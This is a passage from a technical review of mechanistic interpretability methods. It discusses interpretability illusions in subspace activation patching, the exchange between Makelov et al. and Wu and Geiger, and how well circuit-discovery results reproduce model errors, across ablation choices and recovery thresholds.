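This replaces the activation's component along v and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that patching one neuron is a special case, because each neuron corresponds to one axis of the activation space.

Researchers often find the direction v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to adjust v until patching along it changes the output as intended. The training objective depends only on the output, so the patch can produce that output through any path.

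*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how patching a direction can produce the intended output through a path that is normally inactive. Its main case is the hidden layer of an MLP. In GPT-2 small, this layer has 3,072 numbers, which an output matrix W_out maps to the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer therefore have no effect on the MLP's output. These dimensions form the null space of W_out, and the remaining dimensions form its row space.

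The misleading direction combines two vectors, each of which does nothing when patched alone:

1. Take a vector d of length 1 in the null space along which the two prompts' activations differ by some amount Δ. Patching along d has no effect, because W_out ignores it.
2. Take a vector e of length 1, at right angles to d, along which the two prompts have the same activation. Moving along e would push the output towards the intended answer, but patching along e has no effect because there is no difference to copy.
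3. Combine them as v = (d + e) / √2. The activations differ along v by Δ / √2, and all of this difference comes from d.
4. Patch along v. This adds (Δ / √2) v to the activation, which equals (Δ / 2) d + (Δ / 2) e. The MLP ignores the part along d, and the part along e changes its output by (Δ / 2) W_out e.

Makelov and colleagues call d causally disconnected and e dormant. The prompts differ along d, which the model ignores, and the patch uses that difference to push the activation along e, where the prompts do not differ. They also prove that the patch works best with equal parts of d and e. If α is the angle between v and d, the patch moves the activation along e by Δ cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees.

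Their toy network, for example, turns a number x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first value has no effect on the output, the second is always 0, and the third carries x. The table shows the results of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. A score of 100 percent means the output becomes 5.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden values afterwards | Output | Score |
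|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 0% |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0% |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 0% |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) / √2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 100% |
| Direction (1, −1, 0) / √2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 | −100% |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 100% |

Patching the direction (1, 1, 0) / √2 scores as high as patching h₃, although the network normally sends x through h₃ alone. This patch sets h₂ to 2, which no input to this network can produce. Patching the whole (h₁, h₂) plane scores 0, because the perpendicular direction in that plane has an equal and opposite effect.

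### The name-position experiment in GPT-2 small

To look for the same effect in a real model, Makelov and colleagues used pairs of IOI prompts that differ only in the order of the names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". The right answer to both is "Mary". The S-inhibition heads signal which position to avoid, and the name movers in later layers use this signal to pick a name. If a patch transfers only this signal from the other prompt, the name movers should attend to the wrong name and the model should answer "John".

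They measured success by the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD):

FLDD = 1 − (patched logit difference) / (original logit difference)

The FLDD is the mirror score N with a baseline of zero. It is 0 if the patch changes nothing, 100 percent if the names end up equally likely, and 200 percent if the logit difference favors "John" by as much as it favored "Mary" before the patch. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which "John" is the model's top prediction.

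They trained one DAS direction in the hidden layer of the MLP in layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer, both at the last token. They computed a third from the gradient of the name movers' attention, which gives the direction that most strongly shifts that attention from one name to the other. They tested all three on names, objects, places and sentence templates not used in training.

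| Patched activations | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
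| Gradient direction in the residual stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Its row-space part | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| Its null-space part | 2.2% | 0.0% |

For the MLP, the row space contains the directions that W_out passes on. Every direction in the residual stream can be read by some later component, so for the residual stream the researchers used the 192 dimensions that the three name movers read.

Patching along the MLP direction removes almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole hidden layer slightly increases it. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its null-space part, while the residual-stream directions keep nearly all of theirs. Although the DAS and gradient directions in the residual stream come from different methods, their cosine similarity is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

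In a further control, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones of similar scale. They trained a direction in this random layer and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than the direction in the trained MLP did, so the effect is not good evidence about what the MLP learned. They conclude that the effect depends mainly on where the MLP is in the network, between the heads that write the position signal and the heads that read it.

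They expect the same in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The signal normally bypasses the MLP, but the MLP also reads it, so the MLP's hidden activations differ between the prompts. W_out can also write in nearly any direction of the stream, including the one the later component reads.

Makelov et al. (2023) studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found that patching one direction in an MLP's hidden layer could make "The Eiffel Tower is in" continue with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction in the null space of the MLP's output weights, or when they patched the whole hidden layer. They also showed that such a patch is nearly equivalent to a small edit of the MLP's weights. This would explain why researchers can change a fact by editing a layer that does not store it.

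### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the inventors of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard these cases as discoveries about how networks represent information. Activations vary in whatever directions the inputs produce, and nothing forces this variation to avoid the null space of the next matrix. A direction that faithfully describes the network will therefore often have a null-space component.

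They use the toy network to argue that the row-space test rejects genuine directions. The direction of h₃, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine one, has a null-space part of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a row-space part of (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along only the row-space part changes it from 1 to 1.8, which is 20 percent of the full effect, so the test makes the genuine direction look illusory.

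This result holds only if the row-space part keeps its reduced length of about 0.45. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the row-space part to that length gives an output of 5, so the direction keeps its whole effect. The reply states in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but it makes it smaller.

The test cannot distinguish the two directions in this example, because with rescaling, the row-space part of the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) / √2 also gives 5. The toy network has a single output, so its row space is a line, and the row-space parts of all directions differ only in length and sign. This problem does not arise in GPT-2 small, where the row space of the MLP has up to 768 dimensions.

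The reply's second objection is that the FLDD can be large when the model's behaviour barely changes. If a patch lowers the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 in a choice between two answers, the FLDD is about 50 percent. Wu, Geiger and colleagues read an interchange accuracy of 4.2 percent as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 small gets about 92 percent of these prompts right.

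That example has an original logit difference of only 0.02. The average on Makelov and colleagues' prompts was about 3.3, so an FLDD of 46.7 percent corresponds to roughly 1.5 logits, which cuts the odds in favour of the right name by a factor of almost five. Four heads write the position signal and three read it. Makelov and colleagues argue that a single component should not be expected to flip the answer by itself, but that three components with this effect would flip it.

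The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that such a direction overfits and supports only the trivial claim that the model returns the answer it received from the other prompt. They would train on many examples and test on others. In the conference version of the original paper, which Geiger co-wrote, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect seems to be strongest when researchers overfit to a small dataset.

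### What remains in dispute

The two groups agree on much of the IOI evidence. Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the experiment and measured an interchange accuracy of 70 percent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 percent in the MLP. They also concluded that the position signal arrives through attention and the MLPs carry almost none of it. The groups disagree about whether the MLP direction is a false positive or a real but unused structure in the network.

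Patching the whole hidden layer cannot show whether the MLP plays no role or contains two subspaces whose effects cancel, because the patch would have no effect in either case. Makelov and colleagues accept that both descriptions fit and that nobody has a definition of the true explanation. They prefer the first because strong features that cancel almost exactly seem unlikely to be common, and because their argument predicts a misleading direction in every MLP on the path. The random-weights control supports them by showing that a direction can have this effect without any learned structure in the MLP, but it does not prove that the trained MLP lacks such structure.

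Tanyel and Ayvaz describe the excess another way. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. Under this approximation, patching one part can have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest has the opposite effect. The remaining 3,071 dimensions of the MLP's hidden layer would then account for −54.7 percentage points (−8 minus 46.7).

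They trace most of this excess to the training objective. Standard DAS uses a cross-entropy loss, which keeps decreasing as the effect grows, even after the patch has reproduced the output of the other prompt. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way at the end of the network moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the whole prompt, a recovery score of 300 percent. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the prompt. They recommend the whole-activation patch as a reference because it involves no training.

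By that standard, even the residual-stream direction, which both groups accept, is somewhat inflated, with an FLDD of 140.7 percent against 123.6 percent for the whole stream. An excess alone does not prove that the mechanism is wrong. The MLP direction is suspect because the whole layer has no effect in the intended direction and because most of the direction's effect depends on its null-space part.

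### How often it happens outside constructed cases

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* divides departures from a model's natural activations into harmless ones, which have no effect on later layers, and pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can tell the two apart. In four language models, they planted pathways that stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt. Because they had planted the pathways, they could switch them off and see which successful patches depended on them.

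On a task about gendered pronouns, DAS often found the planted pathways. When these pathways were visible in the activity of individual neurons, they dominated 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes. Measuring the patched activation's distance from natural activations did not help identify misleading patches, which tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones. The two standard distance measures had an area under the ROC curve of 0.21 to 0.46 on this task, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

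Liu and Chen's test restricts every later neuron to the range it has in normal runs with the same output, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. It worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, with areas under the curve of 0.82 to 1.00. It was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. Liu and Chen made all their patches in the residual stream, so this result is reassuring there but does not measure the risk in MLP hidden layers. When they trained DAS in Qwen2.5-7B while excluding the directions that normally carry the signal, about 30 percent of its successes on subject-verb agreement at the final token depended on neurons outside their normal ranges.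 Liu and Chen call these successes candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism in the unmodified model.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because every update to a token position passes through it, so no signal at that position can bypass the patch. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice, but looks for subspaces whose activations are as independent of each other as possible rather than subspaces that maximize the effect of a patch.

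The toy network shows why looking for independent subspaces should help. Its activations along (1, 1, 0) / √2 and (1, −1, 0) / √2 are equal for every input, so replacing one and keeping the other creates a state that no input produces. Because the two directions are completely dependent, such a method would not separate them. The model may still not use an independent subspace, so Makelov and colleagues also checked which heads write to their residual-stream direction and which heads read it.

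## Circuits that match the average score but not the model's behaviour

A patched direction can restore the output through a path the model does not normally use, and a whole circuit can also score well without matching the model's behaviour. A circuit's recovery score is usually an average over many prompts, so the circuit can match the model's average while choosing different answers on particular prompts. The two differ most on prompts the model gets wrong.

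### Why one average cannot identify a circuit

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so there are more than 10^780 ways to choose 1 percent of them. Nearly all of these circuits would score badly, but many can reach the same high score. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect a circuit to be close to unique only if it is also complete, meaning it includes every important component, even those that work against the right answer. As the cancellation example showed, an incomplete circuit can score exactly 100 percent.

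The average also gives little weight to the model's mistakes. If the model gets a fraction ε of the prompts wrong, its average logit difference is

m = (1 − ε) m_ok + ε m_err

where m_ok is the average over the prompts it gets right and m_err the average over its errors. In one set of 100,000 IOI prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884, so ε is 0.9 percent. Suppose that the model's logit difference on each of these 884 prompts is −0.5 and a circuit's is +0.5 (invented figures). The circuit then reproduces none of the model's errors, but its average is only 0.009 higher, which is a quarter of a percent of the usual 3.56.

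Counting how often the circuit and the model give the same answer does not solve the problem, because a rule that always outputs the indirect object would match GPT-2 small on 99.1 percent of these prompts and reproduce none of its errors.

### Separating right answers from errors

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured agreement on the two groups of prompts separately. For each prompt they fixed a list of possible answers and took the one with the highest logit as the model's choice, then did the same for the circuit. They report two percentages:

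- Correct agreement is the share of the prompts the model gets right on which the circuit gives the same answer.
- Error agreement is the share of the prompts the model gets wrong on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

A circuit that answers correctly where the model fails therefore loses error agreement, and so does one that makes a different mistake.

| Task | Model | Possible answers | Errors in the test set |
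|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The two names | 884 of 100,000 |
| Docstring completion | Four-layer attention-only model | 14 argument names | 3,536 of 10,000 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B | Answer letters | 91 and 261 of 1,188 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder questions) | Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Answer letters | 122, 237 and 271 of 586 |
| Subtraction | Llama-3.1 8B | Numbers from 0 to 99 | 56 of 1,000 |

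The last three tasks come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Zhang and colleagues left out Greater-Than because GPT-2 small makes no errors on it. They also left out two benchmark tasks with only five and seven errors. On IOI they considered only the two names, so the study does not cover prompts where the model ranks another word above both names.

### The main results

The tests on IOI and docstring completion covered circuits that researchers had found by hand and others from three automated methods: ACDC, EAP-IG (Hanna and colleagues' gradient method) and Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep. All three methods aimed to minimize the KL divergence from the full model's output, so they were searching for circuits that reproduce the model's errors too.

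Besides mean and resample ablation, the study used optimal ablation, which replaces each omitted component with a constant trained to keep the output close to the full model's. The recovery score uses the logit measure with the empty circuit as its baseline. Each cell below lists the recovery score, correct agreement (%) and error agreement (%), in that order. Some correct-agreement figures are sums of the published error agreement and the published gap, so they may be off by 0.1 percentage points.

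| Task and circuit | Size | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 / 99.5 / 15.2 | 0.644 / 91.2 / 40.6 | 0.906 / 100.0 / 10.0 |
| IOI, ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 / 97.3 / 11.8 | 0.887 / 91.5 / 24.8 | 0.869 / 99.7 / 8.1 |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 / 99.1 / 41.7 | 0.905 / 97.8 / 51.4 | 0.985 / 99.8 / 44.0 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 / 98.3 / 11.4 | 1.002 / 93.7 / 17.6 | 0.971 / 99.2 / 15.2 |
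| Docstring, by hand | 8 heads | 1.017 / 77.1 / 35.8 | 0.765 / 47.2 / 38.9 | 0.998 / 81.6 / 42.5 |
| Docstring, ACDC | 129 edges | 0.729 / 67.7 / 53.3 | 0.918 / 71.7 / 56.3 | 1.006 / 83.4 / 41.5 |
| Docstring, ACDC | 52 edges | 0.990 / 74.8 / 37.2 | 0.866 / 59.0 / 42.0 | 0.898 / 78.9 / 39.1 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 500 edges | 0.651 / 65.6 / 69.4 | 0.842 / 66.3 / 66.3 | 1.043 / 89.9 / 60.0 |

Under mean ablation, the manual IOI circuit scores 0.956 but reproduces only 15.2 percent of the model's errors. The automated IOI circuits score between 0.987 and 1.486 and reproduce 11.4 to 41.7 percent of the errors. All four circuits reproduce more than 97 percent of the model's correct answers, but they also answer correctly on most of the prompts the model gets wrong.

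With only two possible answers, a coin toss would reproduce half of the model's errors. The IOI circuits reproduce fewer because they are too accurate. Error agreement can therefore rise when a circuit gets worse, so it needs to be reported with the percentage of the model's correct answers that the circuit gets wrong. Under resample ablation, the manual circuit's error agreement rises to 40.6 percent, but it also starts to fail on 8.8 percent of the prompts the model gets right. Over the 100,000 prompts, it reproduces about 360 of the model's mistakes and makes roughly 8,700 new ones.

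In the docstring task, a random guess among 14 names would match an error about 7 percent of the time, so agreement on errors is more informative there. Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduces 69.4 percent of the model's errors and 65.6 percent of its right answers. Of the four docstring circuits, it reproduces the errors best but has the lowest recovery score under that ablation.

### Where the gap shrinks

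Models tend to make errors when two answers are nearly tied, and a small disturbance can then change which one they output. To test whether this explains the gap, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a prompt that the model got right by the same margin, to within 0.1 logits. They found matches for 805 of the 884 IOI errors. Under mean ablation, the manual IOI circuit still gave the same answer as the model on 94.9 percent of the matched right answers and 14.8 percent of the errors. Across all twelve IOI settings, the gap ranged from 22 to 88 percentage points.

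Close calls explain much more of the gap on the benchmark tasks. For Llama on ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 2 percent of the edges agreed with the model on 80.0 percent of all right answers but only 46.7 percent of the matched ones, which is lower than its 54.9 percent agreement on errors. For Gemma on ARC-Easy, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained for circuits with 5, 10 and 20 percent of the edges. These Gemma circuits still score very well on the benchmark's own measure, with a CMD of 0.039, where 0 is a perfect match.

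A gap can be small because agreement is low. For the manual docstring circuit, switching from mean to resample ablation narrows the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 points, mainly because correct agreement falls from 77.1 to 47.2 percent.

Errors could also be missing because the search methods rarely see any. But on ARC-Challenge, 38 percent of the prompts that Gemma's circuits were built from were errors, and a circuit with 1 percent of the edges still reproduced 80.3 percent of the right answers and 54.4 percent of the wrong ones. The researchers then tried several ways of recovering the errors:

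| Change | Error agreement | Correct agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Give errors half of the total weight in ACDC's search (IOI) | 9.3% → 37.0% | 98.7% → 91.0% |
| Run ACDC on 500 errors and 500 right answers (IOI) | 9.3% → 44.2% | 98.7% → 91.4% |
| Add a fitted bias for each answer letter (Qwen, ARC-Challenge) | 38.5% → 62.8% | 59.3% → 70.3% |
| Add selected heads to the manual circuit (IOI) | 14.2% → 75.1% | 99.3% → 98.9% |

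Reweighting reduces the circuit's overall agreement with the model. On 100,000 IOI prompts, of which the model gets 884 wrong, the changes in the first row would mean that the circuit reproduces about 245 more errors but disagrees with the model on about 7,600 more of the prompts that the model gets right. Averages taken over the model's error prompts also worked better as replacement activations, but raising the logit of the subject's name did at least as well.

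The bias for each answer letter improved both percentages, but it corrects the circuit's output without adding any of the model's computation. The successful repair in the last row comes from a case study of the manual IOI circuit.

### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues mean-ablated every head output outside the manual circuit and searched 3,574 possible additions, each consisting of one head at one kind of position in the sentence. They shortlisted additions using gradients, tested these exactly, and chose the combination that raised error agreement most, with penalties for size and for losing more than half a percentage point of correct agreement. The search ended with 63 additions, more than twice the size of the original circuit.

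They then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of these errors than the manual circuit but lost 106 right answers. Random extensions with a matched structure reached 17.3 to 41.3 percent error agreement, far below the extended circuit's 75.1 percent. Shifting the manual circuit's logits towards the subject, by an amount that lost the same number of right answers, reached only 20.4 percent. So neither simply adding heads nor a general bias towards the wrong name accounts for the improvement.

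The extension also did better under resample ablation, which the search had not used. Error agreement rose from 40.9 to 60.9 percent and correct agreement from 91.4 to 97.7 percent. But on another 5,200 prompts, correct agreement under mean ablation fell by 0.85 points, more than the search's limit of half a point.

Activation patching then showed two ways the missing heads cause errors. One involves the object being given. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small wrongly prefers "Courtney". The missing heads pass information about the object to the S-inhibition heads. This changes the S-inhibition signal, which makes the name movers attend more to the repeated name. Patching only this signal change into the manual circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 recovered errors.

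To check the role of the object word, the researchers left the prompt unchanged but replaced the information from that word's position with what the model computes for "snack". This made the correct name score higher again on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so these heads carry much of the object's influence. The experiment does not show which property of a bone makes the model choose the wrong name.

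The other route starts in the first layer, where five heads change how the model represents the indirect object. The name movers then retrieve it less strongly, while the heads that suppress names retrieve it more strongly. Patching this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

The manual circuit describes how GPT-2 small identifies the repeated name and avoids predicting it. This description can be correct even though it omits the influence of an irrelevant object word, which sometimes determines the answer. The omission may be acceptable to researchers studying how the model solves the task, but not to anyone trying to diagnose a failure.

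Zhang and colleagues call reproducing errors a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation of the model's behaviour. If a circuit contains everything that determines the model's choice, it must also produce the model's wrong choices, so a large gap between its errors and the model's shows that something is missing or that the ablation disturbs what is left. High error agreement does not show that the circuit reaches the wrong answer in the same way as the model, because a bias added to the output can also raise agreement, as can noise when there are only two answers.

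### Many circuits for one mechanism

Several circuits that score well on one task may be rival explanations or different subsets of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target.

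They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands looked different, and rarer words produced larger circuits in the four larger models. Someone comparing the diagrams might conclude that a model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

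To check, the researchers took the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges found in only one band. If those extra edges were specific to their own band, they should have helped other bands much less. Transfer efficiency is the average gain in accuracy on the other conditions divided by the gain on the edges' own condition, so 100 percent means the edges help the other conditions as much, on average, as their own.

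| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Two circuits found for the same band overlap only slightly more than circuits found for different bands, so most of the variation between circuits comes from the search. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 percent of edges appeared in all three runs for a band, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the test prompts of the other runs. Keeping the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions, rather than only those shared by all five, closed at least 99 percent of the accuracy gap with the full circuits, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was unstable.

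Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared every circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of edges. Each of the 75 circuits beat all 100 of its random sets. Adding random edges to the shared core raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points, while adding the band-specific edges raised it by 12 to 76 points. The band-specific edges therefore contribute to accuracy, but they perform the same function for every band.

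The random sets did not have to form connected paths from input to output, so many of them probably could not carry the signal. Scoring higher than the random sets rules out chance but does not show whether other good circuits exist, and this study found many good circuits.

A control experiment shows that the method can detect rival mechanisms when they exist. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on the first token. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other (transfer efficiency of −6 percent).

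The evidence therefore favours the view that the circuits for this copying task are versions of one mechanism, and a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar transfer. However, different circuits do not always share a mechanism, since those for the two rules in the control experiment did not.

The comparison also measured accuracy, which can hide differences on individual prompts. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 percent of prompts. These models answered at least 92.9 percent of the prompts correctly, and the transfer test did not examine whether the circuits shared the models' remaining errors.

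The overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to how well each performs the other's task. Hanna and colleagues found that their circuits for naming categories and for naming a capital's country shared 58 percent of their combined nodes. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task.

Scores also depend on how strictly researchers remove the rest of the model. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of any component that the circuit uses, including those the search rejected. In the copying task, this raised the accuracy of the fully shared edges by 22 to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the chosen edges, so a shared core that recovered very little by itself could look almost complete.

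### The 85 percent convention

Researchers often call a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85 percent of the gap. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that recovered at least 85 percent of performance with 1 to 2 percent of the edges, and used the smallest such circuit to compare tasks. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used the same threshold for refusal and sycophancy, and Zhang and colleagues used it to choose the size of their EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how models represent gender, uses a lower threshold of 80 percent.

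Hanna and colleagues state the threshold as a goal and do not derive it. It works as a stopping rule because it makes circuits from different methods comparable in one respect, so researchers can compare their sizes. It is less useful for judging whether a circuit matches the model's behaviour, both because it depends on the baseline and the output measure and because high-scoring circuits can differ widely in how many of the model's errors they reproduce. In Zhang and colleagues' IOI results, 11 of the 12 scores are above 0.85, but the circuits with those scores reproduce between 8.1 and 51.4 percent of the model's errors.

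Choosing the smallest circuit that passes also produces circuits that barely pass. The docstring EAP-IG circuit scored above 0.85 on the prompts used to select it but 0.842 on new prompts under the same ablation. Passing doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. In *GKnow*, a circuit found for predicting gender from stereotypes scored higher on predicting gender from pronouns than the circuit found for the pronoun task.

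Circuit size should be reported alongside the score. The IOI circuit from EAP-IG reproduces the most errors of the four circuits under every ablation, but it contains 20 percent of GPT-2 small's edges, at least ten times the share Hanna and colleagues were aiming for.

### Checks for a circuit with a high score

Each of the following checks can expose a problem that the average recovery score hides:

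| Check | What to report | What a good result rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Correct and error agreement, and the number of errors | The circuit does the task but omits what makes the model fail | The circuit reaches the same wrong answers by another route |
| Per-prompt agreement | Share of prompts with the same choice, and the typical size of the raw error | Overshoot on some prompts hides shortfall on others | The circuit and the model agree by coincidence |
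| Random circuits of the same size | The score beside those of at least 100 random circuits | Any circuit of this size would do as well | Other circuits do equally well |
| Other prompt distributions | Scores on new templates, and each circuit's score on the other's prompts | The circuit depends on one wording, or two circuits are wrongly taken for rivals | The circuit fails on prompts nobody tried |
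| A second ablation | The score, both agreement figures and the ranking of circuits under each ablation | The result depends on one choice of replacement values | Both ablations disturb the circuit in the same way |

The error check is informative only if the model makes enough errors. With five errors, one prompt changes the result by 20 percentage points. When there are more than two possible answers, Zhang and colleagues also suggest reporting how often the circuit gives any wrong answer on the prompts the model gets wrong, because making a different mistake is not the same failure as answering correctly. They recommend plotting both kinds of agreement over a range of circuit sizes, since the gap could be unusually large or small at any single size.

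Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) formalise the per-prompt check in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. If a circuit is equivalent to the model, each should do better than the other on about half of the prompts. All four circuits they tested from trained transformers, including the IOI circuit, failed. Passing would still be weak evidence, because the test measures how often each does better but not by how much. A circuit could pass while scoring far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the rest.

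The IOI circuit also failed the other two strict tests. With the circuit ablated, the performance of the rest of the model still depended statistically on that of the full model, and removing about 20 percent of the circuit's edges had little effect on how well it matched the model. Two circuits in models compiled from known programs passed all three tests, which suggests that the tests do not reject every circuit.

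Shi and colleagues compared the IOI circuit with random circuits of various sizes. They built the random circuits from paths that run from the input to the output, which is a harder comparison than random edges. The IOI circuit matched the model better than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges. The same circuit can therefore be far better than chance and still measurably different from the model. A comparison at equal size alone would have shown only that it was far better than chance.

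Checking the score under a second ablation matters most when researchers use it to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four automated methods. They measured how often the circuit with the better KL score agreed less often with the model's answers on new prompts. On Greater-Than, where the model's own answers were all valid, they counted valid answers instead. They always measured the answers under resample ablation, but computed the KL score under one of three ablations. Across four tasks with trained language models, the circuit with the better KL score did worse on the answers in 18.0 percent of pairs when the score used resample ablation, 27.6 percent when it used mean ablation and 41.2 percent when it used zero ablation.

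Part of the 18 percent is probably noise. Following the score under resample ablation lowered agreement by only 1 to 2 percentage points on average, and the test sets had 100 prompts, so many pairs differed by only one or two prompts. Measuring the answers under resample ablation also favours scores computed with the same ablation.

Some reversals are too large to dismiss in this way. When Geng and colleagues made rival Greater-Than circuits by swapping components in and out of the published one, zero ablation ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4 percent of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. Using several output measures only partly protected against reversals. Among the circuits from automated methods, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all ranked the worse circuit higher in 8.5 percent of comparisons.

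Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the ablation, which gives the circuit's components inputs they would not normally receive. They selected 100 wrong rankings that persisted on new prompts and restored the normal activations of some omitted edges for both circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of edges that corrected the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. They tried up to 50 sets per case, so some successes may be due to luck, but the result supports their explanation. A ranking that reverses under a second ablation therefore gives little reason to prefer either circuit until someone has checked how each behaves on individual prompts.
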